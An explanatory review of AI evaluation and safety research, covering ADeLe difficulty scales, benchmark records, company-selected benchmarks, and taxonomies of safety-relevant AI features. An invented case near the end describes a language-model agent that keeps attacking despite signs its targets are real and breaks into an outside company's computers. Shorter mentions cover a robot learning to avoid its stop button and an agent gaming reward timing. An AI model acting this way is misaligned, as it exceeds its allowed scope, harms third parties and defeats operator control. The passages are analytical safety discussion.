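ADeLe rates a question's difficulty on 18 scales instead of one. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how much material it contains. Each scale has a rubric with levels from 0 to "5 or above", and a language model uses the rubrics to rate every question. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might get level 4 for modelling minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

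Tests of an AI system then give it an ability level on each scale. Suppose, in a shortened version with four scales, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because its second ability is too low. An average score can't explain a failure this way. For example, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, but nobody could tell from that number which problems it would get wrong.

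Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions and tested 15 language models. They predicted results on individual questions better than rival methods did, especially on unfamiliar benchmarks. They also found that many benchmarks require abilities their designers didn't mean to test, or lack questions at some levels of the ability they did mean to test. Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what matters* and similarly concluded that very few tested capabilities rigorously.

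One of the two extra scales covers the amount of material in a task, which can distort a difficulty measure. If an exercise contains ten simple additions and counts as correct only when all ten are right, more systems will fail it, but the arithmetic is no harder. A system that gets each addition right 95% of the time would pass about 60% of such exercises. A difficulty measure based on failure rates would rise, while ADeLe would give the exercise a higher rating for amount of material and the same rating for quantitative reasoning.

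The levels no longer depend on which systems take the test, so this is a stronger reply to the objection than was possible in the 2021 paper. But they depend on rubrics that people wrote and a language model applied. The top category may also become a problem as models improve, because it groups all the hardest questions together. Other researchers are already using the scales. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper on measuring what AI systems tend to do as well as what they can do, uses them to predict the risk of failure before a model answers.

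### One index or many scales

The research group Epoch AI instead combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. This helps because benchmarks become less useful for distinguishing between models as scores approach full marks, and a common scale lets forecasters compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. If abilities mostly rise together, a single number also loses little information.

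Both papers support the argument against it. Agents A, B and C all have a capability of 5, though they would be useful for very different things. Zhou and colleagues found that different abilities improve for different reasons. Larger models mainly had more knowledge, while models that work through a problem step by step before answering were better at reasoning and, more surprisingly, at social understanding. Two models could therefore reach the same total with different strengths. Zhou and colleagues also objected that scales estimated from a particular set of models and benchmarks depend on that set, a long-standing problem with item response theory.

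A single index seems reasonable for measuring how fast AI is improving overall. It is a poor basis for forecasting which jobs or dangerous tasks AI will become able to do, because those depend on particular abilities.

### Who sets the records

In the second 2021 study, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues examined who produced benchmark results. They took 25 popular benchmarks from Papers With Code, a public website that collected published results. They linked about 2,000 results to the papers that reported them, and through those papers to researchers and institutions.

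They then looked for communities, meaning groups of researchers and institutions with many links among them. These links went beyond writing a paper together. For example, if Ana at a university writes with Ben at a company, and Ben's colleague Carla writes with Dev at another university, Ana and Dev may belong to one community even though they have never worked together. The study cites a standard algorithm for finding such groups, which starts with every member separate and repeatedly merges the most closely linked groups.

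Communities were more likely to improve the best score if they were "hybrid, multi-institution and persevering", where "hybrid" means combining universities with companies. According to *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022), the study found that most of these communities brought together American or Asian universities and large technology companies such as Google or Facebook.

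This does not show that collaboration causes records, because large companies also have more computing power and groups that persevere make more attempts. If every attempt had a 10% chance of setting a record, a group that tried ten times would have a 65% chance of setting at least one, even if it were no more skilled than a group that tried once.

Most charts of progress show only record scores, but lower scores matter too. As the cost framework implies, some may come from systems that need fewer resources or are easier to reuse. Lower scores also help explain why a curve has flattened. Ott and colleagues list three possible causes: the technology has stalled, researchers have lost interest, or scores have reached the benchmark's ceiling. If many groups keep submitting results and none beats the record, lost interest is an unlikely explanation. If submissions have mostly stopped, the flat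 curve is weak evidence of what AI can do, because it depends partly on who chose to compete.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warned that their results do not extend beyond the 25 popular benchmarks they selected, which had about 80 results each. That many results is unusual. In a later and much larger study, Ott and colleagues collected 3,765 benchmarks in language and vision, and only about half had results from three or more points in time.

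Rapidly rising records can also mislead. According to *AI research* (2021), a summary from the European Commission's AI Watch, fast progress may mean that researchers are fitting their systems to the test, and careers and funding can depend on doing so. AI Watch helped fund the study, so the summary is the project's own reading of its results. The summary recommends judging a breakthrough on several dimensions, as the group had argued in 2018. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems with benchmarks, also describes commercial and competitive pressures that put record scores ahead of wider social concerns.

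### Benchmarks that companies choose to show

By 2025 companies were announcing many of the best-known results themselves, in blog posts and press releases. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in 139 model releases that year. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Even the most popular, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the releases.

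Developers also disagreed about what the tests measured. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the releases that used it presented it that way. Others listed it under reasoning or, in one case, "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Known errors seemed to have little effect on which tests developers mentioned. In July 2025 a review found that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. More than 60% of the releases that mentioned the exam came out after the review.

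Baack and colleagues left out the longer technical documents that often accompany a release, so developers' results may overlap more than these figures suggest. But the announcements are what most people see. Forecasters now have to consider which tests a company chose to show, as well as who chose to compete, which was the source of selection in the 2021 study.

Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, found that influence over benchmarks was becoming more concentrated even as more countries and organisations were making models. This is compatible with a wide variety of benchmarks if developers fill their announcements with tests that nobody else uses but still rely on a few common ones for comparison.

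## Which kinds of AI does safety research study? Classifications and document counts

To judge whether safety research covers the right kinds of AI, researchers need a list of those kinds. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors worked towards such a list in three papers. In 2018 they classified AI as a whole. In 2019 they classified the features that make a system safer or more dangerous, and in 2020 they counted the safety documents on each kind of system.

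### Nine ways of describing AI

In *The Facets of Artificial Intelligence*, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues proposed nine "facets" for describing AI, intended to remain useful as trends in the field changed. Each facet is a scale or surface with two or more extremes, called edges, and a system or the whole field can lie anywhere between them. Policy makers had to decide which systems counted as AI in order to regulate them, and conference organisers had to decide which papers were on topic.

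| Facet | Edges | Shift in AITopics documents |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | techniques, applications, tasks | towards applications |
| Referent (the standard for intelligence) | human, universal | none described |
| Generality | specific, general | towards specific systems |
| Location (where a system starts and ends) | integration, distribution | none described |
| Embodiment | physical, virtual | towards virtual systems |
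| Paradigm (here, the kind of mathematics) | discrete, continuous, probabilistic | towards continuous methods, such as deep learning |
| Actor | academia, industry, government, independent | towards industry, mostly at academia's expense |
| Character | empirical, theoretical | towards empirical work |
| Nature | technology, engineering, science, philosophy | towards technology |

The evidence came from two sources. The authors took the papers accepted from 1997 to 2017 by AAAI and IJCAI, two large general AI conferences, and sorted them into 12 areas by keyword. They also searched AITopics, whose software automatically collects news stories, blog entries and research papers, for terms linked to each area in titles, abstracts and topic labels.

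Many areas rose and fell. Cognitive modelling, which imitates human thought, peaked in the 1990s, planning around 2000, and multi-agent systems around 2010. Chess was prominent in the 1980s and 1990s and faded after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Only machine learning rose clearly in both sources, most steeply in the 2010s. The conference data exclude specialist machine-learning conferences because the database had no keywords for them, so those venues can't explain the rise there.

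These figures are shares of each year's documents, so an area's output can grow while its share falls. If planning goes from 100 papers out of 1,000 to 200 out of 4,000, its output doubles but its share drops from 10% to 5%.

The authors warned against using the plots for forecasting because some trends peak and others come in cycles. They were right, since their data showed attention moving towards specific systems, but within five years general-purpose language models were the most discussed kind of AI. They suggested using the counts to find unpopular but important areas, so that the field would be prepared if the dominant approach stalled.

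### Features that bear on safety

For the 2019 survey, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues began with ten features that safety researchers already knew or strongly suspected to matter. They put them in three groups:

- **Inside the system:** whether people can interpret its goals and behaviour, how long it runs without a reset, whether it has a model of itself, and whether it tends to modify itself.
- **Effects of the surroundings on the system:** whether it adapts to feedback, whether it can reach its own code or reward through its surroundings, whether it can change its own inputs and outputs, and whether an operator can stop or correct it.
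- **Effects of the system on its surroundings:** whether it can act physically, for example with a robotic hand, and whether people rely on it to prevent harm, as they might with software that helps to run an energy grid.

They excluded harm caused by people misusing a system that works correctly. Many of the features involve a trade-off. For example, a system that runs for months may detect slow patterns that one that runs for less time would miss, but it also has more time to drift from its specification or carry out a long plan that its operator has overlooked.

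The second half of the survey is broader and more tentative. It covers eight types of characteristic, some taken from cybernetics (the study of control and feedback) and from safety engineering for other machines.

| Type | Question | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | What goes in and out, and when? | A program with no inputs still prints wrong answers |
| Computation | Can it compute anything computable? | A planner gets stuck in a loop and takes ever more computing power |
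| Integration | What does it depend on or connect to? | A robot swarm survives damage but is harder to control |
| Anticipation | What can it predict? | A robot swings a heavy arm without foreseeing the effect |
| Supervision | How do people check and correct it? | A teacher marks an answer wrong without giving the right one |
| Modification | Who or what can change it? | A late change makes earlier tests worthless |
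| Motivation | What does it pursue, and how? | An agent changes its timing to earn more reward without doing better |
| Achievement | What counts as success, and for whom? | An assistant has to help its user and also make money for its seller |

The authors used the example of a program in a maze to separate motivation, achievement and supervision, which are easy to confuse. The program's internal goal may be to get out quickly, while competition judges count how often it steps on the same square twice, and a trainer points it towards the shortest route. A program could do well on one of these criteria and badly on another.

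For interaction, the authors distinguished four cases:

- **No inputs and no outputs.** An isolated simulation looks safe, but they thought it might simulate suffering or evolve something that could break out.
- **Outputs only.** A generator of prime numbers may be wrong, and an "automated philosopher" might persuade readers to harm themselves.
- **Inputs only.** A system that watches television may learn that its own world is artificial and try to reach the outside.
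- **Both.** Most AI systems are of this kind.

The first and third cases are speculative. Timing matters more for ordinary systems. Inputs and outputs may alternate regardless of how much time passes, come at fixed intervals, start only when the other side has finished, or occur at any moment. Most safety research on reinforcement learning assumed that they alternate, as in a board game without a clock. Animals have to act in a world that keeps changing while they decide what to do, and so will many robots.

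The authors also set out five levels of anticipation:

1. The system has no model and repeats whatever has worked.
2. It has a model of the world, so it can predict that an action will break something.
3. It has a model of its own body and can predict where its arm will go.
4. It has a model of other agents and can predict what they will do, think or feel.
5. It has a model of its own mind and knows what it can and can't do.

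More anticipation is not always safer. A system that understands people can avoid upsetting them, but it is also better equipped to deceive them.

### An Atari player and a language-model agent

The survey's example of the lowest level is DQN, DeepMind's 2015 program for Atari games. It gets high scores, but it can't predict whether an action will lead to a particular danger, such as the player being killed. It may learn from many deaths that some actions earn fewer points, but it can't work through a new situation in advance to predict a death.

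DQN's other features on the list suggest little danger. It takes turns with the game, has no body, cannot affect anything outside the game, and nobody relies on it to prevent harm. Its poor anticipation is therefore harmless, though the same weakness in a system driving a car could kill someone. The features matter in combination, but the survey mostly describes them one at a time and gives no rule for combining them.

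An invented case shows how the list applies to a language-model agent, a language model that can use tools such as a web browser or a command line. Suppose testers ask such an agent to break into computers as a security exercise. They tell it that all the computers are simulated, but someone has connected the test machine to the internet by mistake. The agent carries on despite signs that its surroundings are real and breaks into an outside company's system.

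Interaction and integration are the types most likely to reveal this risk. An agent that can send commands is contained only as well as its network connection is restricted. The 2019 paper says that a safety analysis must include everything a system depends on, including the network. But its example is a system that loses a resource it needs, such as a GPS signal, whereas this agent has a connection it is not supposed to have.

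The anticipation levels are less helpful here. Such an agent would rank above DQN because it has some model of the world, but the levels don't show whether that model is accurate or whether the agent acts on it. The survey's entry on self-models is more relevant, since it includes a warning that a system's picture of itself may not match reality.

Two of the ten known features would be falsely reassuring, because an agent that has no physical body and that nobody relies on to prevent harm can still damage other people's computers. The group on effects on surroundings has no entry for purely digital harm to outsiders. The discussion of achievement covers such harm in principle, because it includes side effects and "the infinitely many things that the system should not do".

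A checklist also depends on what the person filling it in believes. The testers in this example think the agent is isolated, so they would probably write "no outside access". The survey might prompt them to check the connection, but they couldn't learn from it that the connection was open.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and several of the same colleagues have since returned to the subject of modification. The 2019 survey noted that many personal assistants keep learning from their users, and that a system may malfunction after adapting for a while. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, which he co-wrote with Lorenzo Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and others, argues that evaluators wrongly treat AI systems as if they stop changing at release. Many systems now have memory features or learn a task from the conversation, and researchers are working on systems whose weights change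 after release.

An agent that saves notes and reads them later is hard to place on the survey's scale of self-modification, because its behaviour changes even though its weights may never change. The 2019 paper partly anticipated this, noting that a system without memory can still be affected by its past because its environment has memory.

### Matching safety issues to artefacts and techniques

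The 2020 paper *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* divides AI paradigms into "artefacts and techniques". Artefacts are the kinds of systems people build, and techniques are the methods used to build them.

In the 2018 paper, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues noted that deep reinforcement learning, evolutionary programming and neuroevolution (in which neural networks evolve) could all play arcade games fairly well. These are different techniques for producing the same kind of artefact, a game player, though the paper didn't use the terms "technique" and "artefact" to make this distinction.

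The distinction matters because a safety issue may come from either the technique or the artefact. The warehouse robot learns to avoid its stop button because of its technique. A program that evolved earlier and no longer learns can't acquire that habit during use, even if it does the same job. But the danger of stopping a traffic-light controller at the wrong moment comes from the artefact, so changing the technique won't remove it.

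The authors used research and media documents from AITopics to examine how safety research was distributed across artefacts and techniques. They conclude in the abstract, without giving figures, that the research was "heavily weighted towards certain research paradigms" and "not sufficiently anticipatory". They recommended that safety researchers state which artefacts and techniques an issue may apply to, so that others can see the gaps.

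Document counts can support the first conclusion. Suppose, for example, that 10% of all AI documents concern reinforcement learning and another 10% concern planning. If 40% of the safety documents concern reinforcement learning and 2% concern planning, safety research is heavily weighted towards reinforcement learning and neglects planning.

The second conclusion needs evidence about timing, because a single total for the whole period would not show a delay. For example, if documents about household robots became common in 2015 but safety documents about them did not become common until 2019, safety research was four years late.

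Keyword searches also have trouble finding work written before its subject got its current name. Hardly anyone in 2017 would have written about the safety of "language-model agents", but researchers were already writing about question-answering "oracles", which modern chatbots resemble in some ways. A search for the modern name would miss that work and understate how much the field anticipated.

### Attention, quality and the case for breadth

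AITopics includes both news and research, so a simple count gives a short news story about a robot accident the same weight as a paper that shows how to prevent such accidents. Twenty weak papers on one technique also count for more than a single paper that solves the problem for another. The counts are therefore evidence of how much attention each technique gets, and a gap in attention is only a reason to look more closely.

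Some safety research also applies to many techniques without naming any. For example, a proof about all agents that maximise a fixed goal might count towards no technique, or only towards the one in its example. Following the authors' advice would help readers and make the counts more accurate.

Concentration may also be sensible, because if one technique is likely to produce the most powerful systems, most safety researchers should probably work on it. Researchers who used the dominant approach were also aware of the problem. Victoria Krakovna and Jan Leike, who both worked on safety in machine learning, discussed the assumptions behind the machine-learning approach at a 2018 conference in London. *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety* says that they took some of those assumptions from a blog post on "the paradigmatic gap".

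Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors replied, in effect, that nobody knows how long the leading technique will stay ahead. In 2019 Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warned against relying too much on the best current theories of AI. The conference data from 2018 give this some support, since planning and multi-agent systems each peaked and then became less prominent. Developers also benefit, because knowing how design choices affect safety sometimes lets them avoid a problem. For example, the survey suggests giving a system a goal with a maximum, beyond which more effort gains nothing, so that it has a reason to stop.

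These arguments justify some spending on less popular approaches, but not any particular amount. The group's earlier cost paper similarly counted diversity of methods as a kind of progress. A field with 50 researchers can't cover every combination of artefact, technique and safety issue. Ten of each would give 1,000 combinations, many of which would be unimportant or make no sense.

### Language models and recent maps of the field

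Later reviews suggest that safety research at AI companies concentrates heavily on deep learning. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) lists two papers under "safety by design", its category for alternatives that might be fundamentally safer than deep learning. One such alternative is Guaranteed Safe AI, which aims to build systems with a formal proof that their risk is below a set threshold.

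Someone who counted only company papers would think Guaranteed Safe AI was more neglected than it was. The review notes that a British government agency was backing the area with £59 million, so it would get attention whether or not companies worked on it.

The figure doesn't show which artefacts safety researchers study, because deep learning is a technique used to build many kinds, including language models, image classifiers, game players and robot controllers. Company researchers probably now work mostly on language models, because those are their employers' main products, but two papers on alternatives to deep learning can't establish that.

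Safety research on other kinds of AI continues outside those companies. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other AI with a physical body, describes three traditions. Engineers of industrial robots analyse hazards and add backup parts. Engineers of robots that work beside people limit force and pressure. Research on the newest AI-controlled machines adds value alignment and monitoring during operation. According to the survey, each tradition added concerns without replacing an earlier tradition.

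How concentrated the field looks therefore depends on what counts as AI safety. A search for the phrase "AI safety" would probably miss many papers on how hard a robot arm may press against a person.

The 2020 distinction does apply to language models. A chatbot, a translator and an agent that runs commands are different artefacts, but developers can build all three from one model. The techniques include training on large amounts of text and, often, reinforcement learning. Many safety issues arise in only some of these artefacts. For example, an agent with a network connection might break into another company's computers, but a chatbot with the same weights that only answers questions can't do so by itself.

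It is less clear whether researchers in 2020 would have thought language models important enough for their own category. OpenAI published GPT-3, the model that drew wide attention to the approach, only about three months before the conference. The Future of Life Institute's grant notice (2023) lists paradigms that include oracles, learning by demonstration, transfer learning and "cognition as a service" (AI that customers use over a network). Modern language models have something in common with all four, so a document about a language model could fit several of the older headings.

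The distinction also leaves out the setting in which people use a system. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues that people can design safety only into and across whole systems, "never solely into AI models". The invented security exercise partly supports this, because closing the connection would stop the same agent from reaching outside computers. But carrying on despite signs that the computers were real would still be a fault in the model. A safety researcher who follows the 2020 paper's advice to name the artefact and the technique should therefore also describe the setting, including what the system can connect to.
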